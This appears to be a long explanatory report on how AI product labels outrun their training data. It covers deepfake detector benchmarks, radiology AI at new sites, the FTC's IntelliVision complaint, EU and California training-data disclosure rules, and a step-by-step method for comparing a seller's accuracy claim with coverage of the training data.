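*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most of it came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free media-checking service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven labellers traced items to their sources, looked for signs of AI, and dropped any whose authenticity they couldn't determine. They also removed images and videos without realistic faces, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well detectors work on other scenes.

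The researchers first ran nine open detectors as published. They then fine-tuned each on 60% of the new data and tested it on the other 40%.

| AUC | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
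| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues put the average fall for video at 50%, a figure others have repeated, but their own table implies about 41%. Either way, most of the detectors performed at close to chance.

Commercial products did better. The test covered 22 models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. The best of the six to eight models of each kind reached 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, so a typical product did worse. Of the images the best image model flagged, 99% were fake, but it caught only 71% of the fakes. The audio score also overstates accuracy, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors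 agreed.

The errors give some evidence of coverage gaps. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. After fine-tuning on data that included such videos, the difference shrank to 5.4%. But the difference for videos altered somewhere other than the face grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Chandra and colleagues think this is partly due to the design of the detectors, since most are built on the assumption that any fake area will be on a face. More varied data might not be enough to fix this problem.

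### Where detectors stand now

The most recent of these tests to run commercial tools on circulating media took place in September 2025. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, most of them American. They note that several companies claim over 98% or 99% accuracy, but four of the tools they tested scored below 65% on images.

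The table shows some of their results. The published percentages imply that the test used 200 fake and 32 genuine images, and 141 fake and 32 genuine videos. These counts can be used to calculate how often each tool passed genuine items.

| | Fakes caught | Genuine items passed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender, images | 94% | 88% | 93.5% | 0.96 |
| AI or Not, images | 88% | 97% | 89.2% | 0.95 |
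| Hive, images | 82% | 97% | 83.6% | 0.94 |
| Winston, images | 57% | 94% | 61.6% | 0.86 |
| AI or Not, videos | 83% | 41% | 75.1% | 0.59 |
| Hive, videos | 34% | 91% | 44.5% | 0.78 |

Calling everything fake would have been 86.2% accurate on the images and 81.5% on the videos. Only four of the nine image tools and none of the three video tools did better. Hive missed 93 of the 141 fake videos and wrongly flagged about three genuine ones, so Lin and colleagues' own numbers contradict their statement that it tended to mistake genuine videos for fakes.

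*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, July 2026) tested five commercial image detectors on 79 fakes and 21 genuine photographs chosen to be difficult. The set included face swaps, stills from generated videos, and real photographs with a small AI edit. Most of the images were very small, at 256 pixels or less on the longer side. The researchers counted an image as flagged if the product gave it at least a 50% chance of being fake.

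| | Fakes caught | Genuine photos passed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 85.7% | 96% | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 90.5% | 85% | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 100% | 49% | 0.92 |
| Hive | 30.4% | 100% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 100% | 41% | 0.70 |

Deshmukh and colleagues call this a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in the field. It included 21 genuine photographs, so misclassifying one changes a product's score on genuine photographs by almost five percentage points. Still, a customer who chose among these products by the name "deepfake detector" could get one that catches nearly every difficult fake or one that misses most of them.

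*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports BitMind's test of its own detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The detector had an AUC of 0.915 on images and 0.822 on videos, slightly better than the best commercial models of December 2024, though BitMind's version is 16 months newer. At a threshold that flagged no more than 1% of genuine videos, however, it caught 24% of the fake ones. A platform that checks millions of mostly genuine videos may need a false-positive rate at least that low.

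For *DF26*, published in September, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, to make 2,420 videos of people speaking in public. Nine research detectors trained on FaceForensics++ had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on a newer collection of face manipulations, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on these videos. People recognised only 52.6% of the fakes. None of the nine detectors is a commercial product, and products trained on newer data may do better. The best current image products can rank fakes above genuine pictures quite reliably, but the evidence for video products is much weaker.

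### Medical images from other clinics

A hospital that buys an AI tool to read scans will use it with its own patients and scanners, which may differ from those in the tool's training data. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* counts 1,016 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2024, 777 of them for radiology. It also cites a review that found that most of the American patient groups used to train deep learning models came from California, Massachusetts and New York. A clearance to read chest X-rays in the United States would also cover patients in the other 47 states.

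Orthodontists measure the position of the jaws and teeth using reference points on an X-ray of the skull, and software can mark those points for them. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthodontics*, a 2026 review, reports that Korean, Chinese and white patients make up most of the training data in the field. Patients from the Gulf, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, along with Indigenous patients, are almost entirely missing. Face shape and jaw angle vary between populations in ways that affect where the points should go. If a seller names no population, an orthodontist in Dubai would reasonably assume the tool works on patients there.

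The review reports that accuracy fell by 20% or more wherever researchers had tested such tools across institutions. It doesn't attribute the fall to ethnicity alone, since clinics also differ in equipment and staff. It cites independent evaluations of Diagnocat, a commercial dental tool, as an example for the field to follow, because they tested the tool on patients whose data the developers hadn't used in training.

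*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a tool catches) stayed above 85% in most tests at new sites. But specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) fell by as much as 24%.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a tool catches 45 of them. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 95 healthy patients. If specificity falls by 24 points to 66%, it flags 323 healthy patients, and the share of flagged patients who have the disease drops from about 32% to 12%. Sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so an advertisement that gave only that figure would still be accurate.

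Average results for a new hospital can also hide differences between its patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* found that several imaging tools performed differently across racial and ethnic groups in the United States. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined how often published validation studies of commercial radiology products gave results by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. These reviews pool many tools, so they are good evidence that performance often falls at a new site, but they can't show that any one product failed because of a gap in its training data.

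### IntelliVision's "millions of faces"

IntelliVision, a San Jose company, sold face recognition software to manufacturers and other large customers. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, announced in December 2024, quotes the company's promise on its website of "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The company also said on the site that the software could detect faces of all ethnicities.

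According to the complaint, IntelliVision trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and created multiple variants of those images. It would have needed an average of 20 images per person to reach even two million. Variants can help software cope with changes in lighting, for example, but they can't add an ethnic group that the original images lack. IntelliVision claimed "millions of images" in one place on its website and "millions of faces" in another. The first claim may have been true, and the FTC challenged only the second.

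IntelliVision also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition software, had tested IntelliVision's algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. As of 19 December 2023, the algorithms were outside the top 100 on one measure, how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST's results also showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, but the complaint doesn't give the size of the differences.

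The complaint also doesn't say who the 100,000 people were. They could have come from every part of the world, in which case the advertised number was wrong but the coverage was fairly good. One would expect a coverage gap to cause unequal error rates, but NIST has found them in many companies' algorithms, often with more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. The FTC's stronger charge is that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim of zero bias.

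The FTC settled the case and made its order final in January 2025. As with Workado, the complaint is an accusation.

### How a label gets broader on its way to the buyer

A label can broaden when a company reuses a model under a new name, as Workado did with its "AI Content Detector". Software can also be hard to notice inside another product. IntelliVision's software went into two products sold by its former parent company, the 2GIG Edge home security system and a smart-home touch panel. Someone buying an alarm has little reason to look up NIST's results for a supplier they may never have heard of.

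Companies also quote results without the test conditions, as Workado did with its 98.3%. According to NewsGuard, Hive says on its website that a 2024 independent study found its image detector "outperforms competing models as well as human expert analysis". Hive may well be reporting the study accurately, but the sentence leaves out which images and competitors were tested, and two years is a long time in this field. The type of image mattered a lot in NewsGuard's own test, where Sightengine's detector caught only 5 of 15 heavily altered images.

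Advertising can also omit a limitation that the documentation states. The Workado advertisements quoted by the FTC left out the model's English-only tag. IntelliVision also claimed, without qualification, that its software "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The FTC alleges that the company's tests couldn't support such an absolute claim and didn't measure how this feature worked across demographic groups. Workado is the clearer example because there is no sign that IntelliVision's engineers had written down a limitation that its marketers then removed.

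Users can broaden a label too. Lin and colleagues tested Incode on political images, although it is mainly designed to check faces for identity verification and rejects pictures without a large enough face. Its AUC was 0.53, which is a good reason not to use it on political images but doesn't show that it is bad at checking identities.

### Poor pictures, new conditions and thresholds

A vendor could fairly object that poor results in the field can have causes other than gaps in the training data. Pictures on social media are small and heavily compressed, a hospital may change its scanning settings, and a threshold that suits one customer may not suit another.

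Thresholds are the easiest of these to check, by comparing AUC with accuracy. In the stress test, Hive had an AUC of 0.90 but an accuracy of 45%, so it usually ranked fakes above genuine photographs but flagged too few of them. A lower threshold would have caught many more. Sightengine, with an AUC of 0.70, would have gained less from adjusting its threshold. The same check would help with the radiology tools that kept their sensitivity but lost specificity, because if their AUC did not fall much at the new hospital, staff could fix much of the problem by adjusting the threshold.

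Lin and colleagues point out that most users of a deepfake detector can't correct its threshold themselves, because they don't know which of their pictures are fake. For them, a badly set threshold is as harmful as a gap in the training data. But a vendor can correct the threshold without collecting new training data.

Miyachi and Uys isolated the effect of image quality by compressing and shrinking the same large set of fake and genuine faces. BitMind's AUC was 0.936 on the originals, 0.855 after compression and 0.799 after shrinking. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test and found little effect for most research detectors, but their pictures had already been through social media, so further damage may have made little difference.

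A fuller test would vary the kind of fake as well. These AUCs are invented:

| | Clean | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps like those in training | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Fully generated scenes | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Here compression lowers AUC by 0.10 for familiar fakes, while a new kind of fake lowers it by 0.30 even when the images are clean, so image quality alone couldn't explain the second drop. The medical equivalent is to scan the same patients on two machines, which isolates the scanner's effect, and then compare different groups of patients on one machine.

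Generated scenes might still simply be harder to detect, whatever a detector has trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested this by giving all the videos the same length, resolution and format, then retraining their best detector on videos from a single recent generator, HunyuanVideo. The detector's AUC on videos from Grok Imagine, a generator absent from the new training data, rose from 0.67 to 0.97, and its average across all the generators rose from 0.76 to 0.82, so the old training data was clearly part of the problem. But newer data didn't reliably solve it. Training on a second generator left the average almost unchanged, and training on a third lowered it to 0.72.

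How a developer trains a detector also affects its accuracy. UFD, one of the image detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024, did not improve in AUC after fine-tuning and reached only 63% accuracy. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) got 81% from the same approach by choosing better training settings. The first result therefore did not prove that the data was inadequate or that the design was hopeless.

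### What a field test can settle

A field test measures the product customers get, including its threshold and the files it refuses to process. It can therefore refute a claim such as "99% accurate" for a given use without any information about the training data. To show that a coverage gap caused a failure, someone must also know what the training data contained.

The result also depends on how the test material was gathered. People sent files to TrueMedia.org partly because they couldn't tell whether the files were real, so that collection is harder than ordinary uploads. But the labellers dropped the cases they couldn't settle, and some of those may have been the hardest.

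Small samples also limit these tests. AI or Not passed 13 of the 32 genuine political videos, so its true rate on similar videos could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Products also change quickly, so a buyer needs to know which version a test used. Several companies told the New York Times that they were about to release major updates. Sometimes the buyer can't even learn which product was tested. Chandra and colleagues' contracts with the vendors, for example, required them to keep the commercial results anonymous.

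## What training-data records reveal and omit

No one can show that a product failed because of its training data without a record of what that data contained. The students who built the model that Workado sold named their training set on a public page, but most developers are much vaguer. For instance, they seldom publish whether a chatbot's refusal training included requests in Amharic.

### Datasheets and model cards

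Much of current practice goes back to two proposals from 2018. One of them, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that dataset creators answer a standard set of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is good for. The paper recommends that creators read the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems early.

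The questions about composition, which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints, are the most relevant to coverage. They include what each item represents, how many items of each type there are, and whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set. For the academic detector, the answer to the first would have been "research abstracts", enough to warn anyone planning to sell the model as a general detector. The questions about cleaning also matter, because a filter can remove a subtype that the collectors had gathered. If a developer drops every text containing obscene words from a safety classifier's data, the classifier may lose many examples of harassment.

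Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a finished model, including its intended uses and its results for different groups and conditions. They accepted that developers often can't publish details of their training data. As a minimum, they suggested something close to a table of training coverage, showing how the data is distributed over the factors that matter, such as groups of people or types of camera.

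Both documents are voluntary, and many developers skip them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an earlier survey of Hugging Face that found cards for only 44.2% of models. Existing documentation tends to be least detailed on the points a reviewer needs to assess coverage. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that documentation of public datasets was most complete on uses and purpose, and least complete on collection and processing. Composition was also poorly documented, and information about these early stages was often missing entirely.

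Records can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing in over 70% of cases and wrong in over 50%. Those rates don't apply to descriptions of a dataset's contents. But a licence is one of the easier facts to copy correctly, so the result is a good reason to inspect a dataset directly instead of relying on its hosting page.

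### Europe's template

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the template they must use. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

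The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The office can order corrections, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

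The template covers every stage of training, but the required detail varies a lot with the source of the data:

| Data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text, images, audio and video | One of three size bands for each, plus general descriptions of the content and languages |
| Free public datasets | Names of the large ones; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images and so on |
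| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer collected | A description of the content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and a general description of the services it came from |
| AI-generated data | Whether it is text, images and so on, and information about the models that generated it |
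| Anything else, such as examples written or labelled by people | A description in prose |

The size bands are very wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers who tick the same box may have used amounts of text that differ 10,000-fold. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used, so a developer who used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. The European Commission also states that developers needn't disclose the exact mix of their data.

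The list of web domains offers the best clues about subtypes. If it includes several Amharic news sites, the developer collected at least some Amharic. A list with no Amharic sites doesn't show that the training data had no Amharic, because the list omits the smallest 90% of domains and Amharic could also have come from a public dataset. Smaller companies may list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

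The template reveals very little about refusal training. Refusal examples usually fall under AI-generated data or "anything else", and neither entry requires a breakdown by kind of harm, language or use of tools. The three million tokens of ethical advice that worked well on Claude Sonnet 4 would make up 0.00003% of a 10-trillion-token collection. A summary would show that the developer had used AI-generated text, and perhaps which model wrote it, but would not have to identify the text's subject.

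The law's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, though the Commission's notice also lists helping other companies judge the diversity of a model's data among its aims. A novelist needs to know whether a developer copied a particular website, and the share of novels in the data matters much less to her.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires high-level summaries of training data with 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data points, and the number of data points, which developers may give as a range. A developer can comply without saying what share of the data any language or topic makes up. The law also doesn't expressly require a searchable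 list of works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn California's AI training-data transparency law days before it took effect. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the company's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision ten days later. The law therefore remains in force, though Sokhansanj wrote in January, in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), that the state had not yet enforced it.

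PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the law's "high-level summary" wording and gave no details of individual datasets. Johnston complains in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's filing reads as if Claude had written it. The prose style isn't evidence that the contents are wrong, though it may suggest that the company put little effort into the filing.

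Both laws also leave out many of the products where the gap between label and data is easiest to see. Text detectors, X-ray readers and face recognition systems generally aren't general-purpose models and don't generate content. Neither law would have required Workado to publish a summary.

### Bielik, Bria and Phi-4

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for European summaries and found four, along with a similar document from Microsoft. They scored each on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had filled in a field clearly and whether a reader could easily find the document. They gave important fields more weight.

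One summary describes Bielik, a Polish language model from the open project SpeakLeash that builds on a model from the French company Mistral. In an optional comment, the project says that the data covers Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the data included some Kashubian, which few summaries would allow. But the comment gives no reason to think that the data included examples of refusing a request in Kashubian. Blankvoort and colleagues deducted points because the summary refers readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets.

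Bria 3.2, a commercial image generator, scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. These scores measure how well a company completed the template. Bria 3.2's maker states that it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, so the company could earn full marks on most sections without revealing much about what the training pictures show. A reviewer who wants to know whether those pictures include South Asian faces could learn more from a badly completed template that lists many datasets.

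Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether the company had used public data is "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft didn't present the document as its official summary, so the scores may be low partly because it was graded as one.

At that time, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Maynard, a blogger who collects the summaries, later counted them for eleven models from seven developers, now including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Maynard also writes that the summaries contain no dataset names, but they do name large public datasets. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab still lists many models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

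OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September and applies to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a later release refuses more requests in Amharic than an earlier one, their shared summary can't show whether OpenAI added Amharic examples in between, unless the company updates it.

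### Thirteen companies scored on transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that measures how much companies disclose about their main AI models. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results or disclose more.

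The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 41 in a year. The researchers call this a deterioration, but they had also replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter, which explains some of the fall.

Two groups of indicators concern the contents of training data. "Data acquisition" has 12, including ones on the largest public datasets and the instructions given to people who write examples. "Data properties" has five: the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could recreate it.

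| | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Even the 15% figure overstates how much the companies disclosed about coverage. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned their single point on data properties for disclosing the size of their data. Writer earned two points, one of them for size. So at least 11 of the 13 companies disclosed neither the mix of languages nor the mix of subjects. AI21 Labs was very open about where its data came from but earned no points for disclosing what the data consisted of.

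The index covers models, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, before enforcement began in Europe. Newer summaries may raise some scores, but they are unlikely to raise the scores on languages and subjects much, because a general description satisfies the template.

### Searching open training data

A few developers publish the training data itself, so a reviewer can search it directly for a subtype. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo language models. Its tool OLMoTrace, released in 2025, can search several trillion tokens of that data in seconds to find passages that contain the same strings of words as a model's answer.

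A match in a text search of the training data proves that the words were there, but the model may have learned its answer from other passages that express the same idea differently. The lack of a match proves even less, because the search misses paraphrases and translations. For example, a reviewer who looks for refusals by searching for "I can't help with that" would miss every refusal in Hausa.

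Reading a random sample avoids the problem of choosing search terms, and its accuracy is easy to calculate. If a subtype makes up a share s of the examples, the chance that none of n randomly chosen examples belongs to it is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for small shares,

s ≈ 3/n

A reviewer who reads a random sample of 3,000 examples and finds no refused tool calls can be about 95% confident that such calls make up less than 0.1% of the data. In a refusal dataset of 20,000 examples, that means fewer than 20. In a pretraining collection of a billion documents, it could still mean almost a million, so sampling works much better for the small datasets used in post-training. The reviewer, whether human or machine, must also be able to recognise refused tool calls.

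### Inferring the contents of closed data

If the training data is secret, the model's tokenizer can reveal a little about it. A tokenizer breaks text into the fragments that a language model processes. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The merge order therefore shows which pairs were common. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase and colleagues used that order to estimate the sample's mix of languages.

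Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sample contains only English and Hausa. The pair "th" appears 30 times per thousand characters in English and once in Hausa, while "ya" appears twice in English and 22 times in Hausa. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ya", then "th" must have been at least as common overall. With α as the share of English,

30α + 1(1 − α) ≥ 2α + 22(1 − α)

which gives α ≥ 3/7, so at least 43% of the sample is English. A published tokenizer contains many thousands of merges, and each adds limits like this one, until only a narrow range of mixtures fits.

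The method's estimates were very close for tokenizers whose training mixtures the researchers knew. They estimated that about 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English. But developers may train a tokenizer on a different sample than the model, and may reuse it for several models. Researchers also have to supply examples of each category of data, so the method can't find categories they didn't think to include. It provides no information about refusal training, which happens after the tokenizer is finished.

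Other methods test whether a model has seen a particular text. A researcher can show the model a passage from a book alongside paraphrases of it and check how often it picks the original. To allow for lucky guesses and differences in style, the researcher repeats the test with passages published after the model's training ended. A clearly higher score on the book suggests that it was in the training data. The test is more useful to an author checking for their own book than to someone reviewing coverage, because recognising one Amharic novel doesn't show how much other Amharic the data contained, and there may be some even if the model doesn't recognise the novel.

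### Reasons for secrecy

In Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". This is a fair point about the exact mixture of data, since a rival could save money by copying one that works. The European Commission accepted this point when it left the exact mixture out of the template.

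Wan and colleagues say that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Developers also have to protect personal information in chats and medical records. Some data is dangerous to release, such as detailed answers a company wrote to questions about weapons to train its safety classifier.

A table showing each subtype's share of the training examples would address most of these concerns. It could show, for example, that 96% of a model's refusal examples were in English and none involved a tool call, without reproducing any example or naming a source. No copyright holder could identify a book from it. Privacy would be a problem only for very small groups, such as patients with a rare disease, and the developer could merge those with others.

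Trade secrecy is a harder concern to satisfy, because the shares reveal part of how a model was trained. Reporting them in broad bands would help, since a reviewer mostly needs to know whether a subtype was absent, rare or common, and a band such as "under 0.1%" shows this without giving a rival much to copy. A developer could also limit the table to post-training data, or show it only to auditors. IBM's full marks suggest that disclosure needn't ruin a company, though IBM has less to lose than a company competing to build the most capable model.

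Misuse is the most serious objection to a public table. If the table shows no training examples of refusals in Amharic, people looking for help with a crime will know which language to try. They can already find this out by experiment or from the refusal rates that researchers publish by language, so the table would mainly save them time. But saving time matters when nobody has discovered the gap yet, and a developer would have good reason to fix such a gap before publishing the table.

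### Why a full record wouldn't settle performance

Even with every training example, someone could predict a model's performance only roughly. Fomin's probes on two language models gave opposite results after training on identical examples. Anthropic's two versions of its ethical advice would have looked identical in any table of topics and formats, although only one worked well. A record can also lead people to underestimate a model, as with the safety classifier that recognised violence without labelled examples of it.

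A training record also contains no information about the buyer. The model's accuracy at a hospital depends on that hospital's mix of patients and scanners (the weights wᵢ in the earlier formula), which the developer may never have known.

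## How to compare a claim with its training data

A reviewer who has a seller's label, some record of the training data and a rough idea of the intended use can compare them in seven steps:

1. Quote the label and write down the claimed task.
2. Divide the task into subtypes by population, language, input format, kind of case, source and date.
3. Enter each subtype's share of the training data, the test data and the expected use, and mark the unknowns.
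4. Check whether the test data and training data share sources.
5. Rank the gaps by share of use and cost of error.
6. Test the worst gaps with fresh cases.
7. Narrow the label, add training data or accept the claim.

In an invented example, a company sells a "harmful request detector" and advertises it as 95% accurate. A firm wants to use it to screen requests to its chatbot and the actions of its AI agents. The firm expects 60% of the material to be English chat, 25% chat in other languages, and 15% agent logs.

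### Writing down the claimed task

The reviewer should copy the seller's exact words and record where and when they appeared, because web pages change. The FTC attached dated captures of Workado's website to its complaint, so the wording is not in doubt.

Short labels tend to overclaim partly because of their grammar. "Detects harmful requests" is a generic statement, like "birds fly". Wilson (2020), in *Constraints on generality*, points out that generic statements don't include the conditions under which they are true. The reviewer has to supply those conditions by writing a longer version of the claim, such as "Given any request to an AI system, in chat or in an agent's log, in any widely used language, the detector correctly sorts it as harmful or harmless 95% of the time."

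This sentence contains several decisions. Someone could argue that a log entry isn't a "request", or that "harmful" leaves out copyright violations. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loose background concept from an explicit definition of it, and both from the test and its individual results. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the loose concept to the test. It helps to have two people write out the claimed task separately, and then to ask the seller about any differences. If the seller replies that the detector is only for chat, agent logs fall outside the claimed task, but the firm still needs to know how the detector handles them.

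### Choosing subtypes without dividing forever

If a reviewer divides a task in six ways, with four categories each, there are 4,096 combinations. Testing each one 200 times would take more than 800,000 cases, so the reviewer has to merge most of the combinations.

A subtype that makes up a share w of use can change overall accuracy by at most w. A language that accounts for 0.5% of the firm's chat can therefore change the total by at most half a percentage point, so it can share a row with other languages unless mistakes in it would be unusually harmful. A larger subtype should have its own row if there is reason to expect different performance on it. Agent logs are one example, because earlier classifiers did very badly on them. English chat doesn't need separate rows for each day of the week, because there is no reason to expect performance to vary by day.

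Psychologists have faced the same problem when describing the limits of their experiments. *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a 2017 proposal by Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay, recommends listing known limits, limits tied to the substance of the study, and untested factors that experts would consider important. Authors can leave out other limits, including those obvious to almost any reader.

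The reviewer should still keep a row for "everything else" and test a random sample from it, because the list may miss subtypes the reviewer hasn't thought of. A combination, such as agent logs in Amharic, needs its own row only if the reviewer has a particular concern about it.

### The coverage table

Three rows are enough to start with:

| Subtype | Share of training data | Share of test data | Share of use | Accuracy |
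|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 97% | 95% | 60% | 96% |
| Chat in other languages | 3% | 5% | 25% | 84% |
| Agent logs | 0% | 0% | 15% | Unknown |

The seller tested the detector on 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful. It classified 1,824 of the 1,900 English prompts correctly and 84 of the 100 prompts in ten other languages, or 95.4% overall. The advertised figure is therefore an accurate average, but the test used a quite different mix of prompts from the firm's.

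Using the bounds from earlier, the two known rows contribute 0.6 × 96% + 0.25 × 84% = 78.6%. The logs can add anything from 0 to 15 points, so overall accuracy lies between 78.6% and 93.6%. On these figures the firm can't get 95% even if the detector classifies every log correctly. (The 84% comes from only 100 prompts, though. If the true figure were 90%, the upper limit would be 95.1%.)

Sometimes this range is enough to decide. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every point in the range. If the firm needs 75% and cares only about overall accuracy, it can buy the detector without testing any logs, but if it needs 85%, it has to test them.

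The table should keep "unknown" separate from "0%". An entry of "0%" means someone checked the record and found no agent logs, while "unknown" means the record is missing or too vague. The number of training examples is also worth recording, because 3% of a million examples is 30,000, which may be enough.

The firm can get the shares of use from its own records, and they will change. If agent logs grow to 30% of use and the two kinds of chat shrink in proportion, the range becomes 64.7% to 94.7%, even though the detector is the same.

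### Test data from the same sources

A test score can be too high when the test and training examples come from the same sources, as happened with Fomin's probe. Splitting one collection at random into training and test sets doesn't prevent this.

The reviewer can compare where the examples in the two sets came from, which AI model generated them, who labelled them and when. Copied examples are the most serious overlap. Two sets with no examples in common can still share a source, for instance if one AI model wrote all the harmful prompts in both.

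If the seller took its English training and test prompts from the same two public collections, the 96% is provisional, and the reviewer should check it with fresh prompts even though English has no coverage gap. Each point lost on English chat would lower the firm's overall score by 0.6 points, compared with 0.15 points for agent logs. If the detector gets 191 of 200 fresh English prompts right (95.5%), the reviewer can leave the 96% in the table.

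### Which gap to test first

A rough score is enough for ranking:

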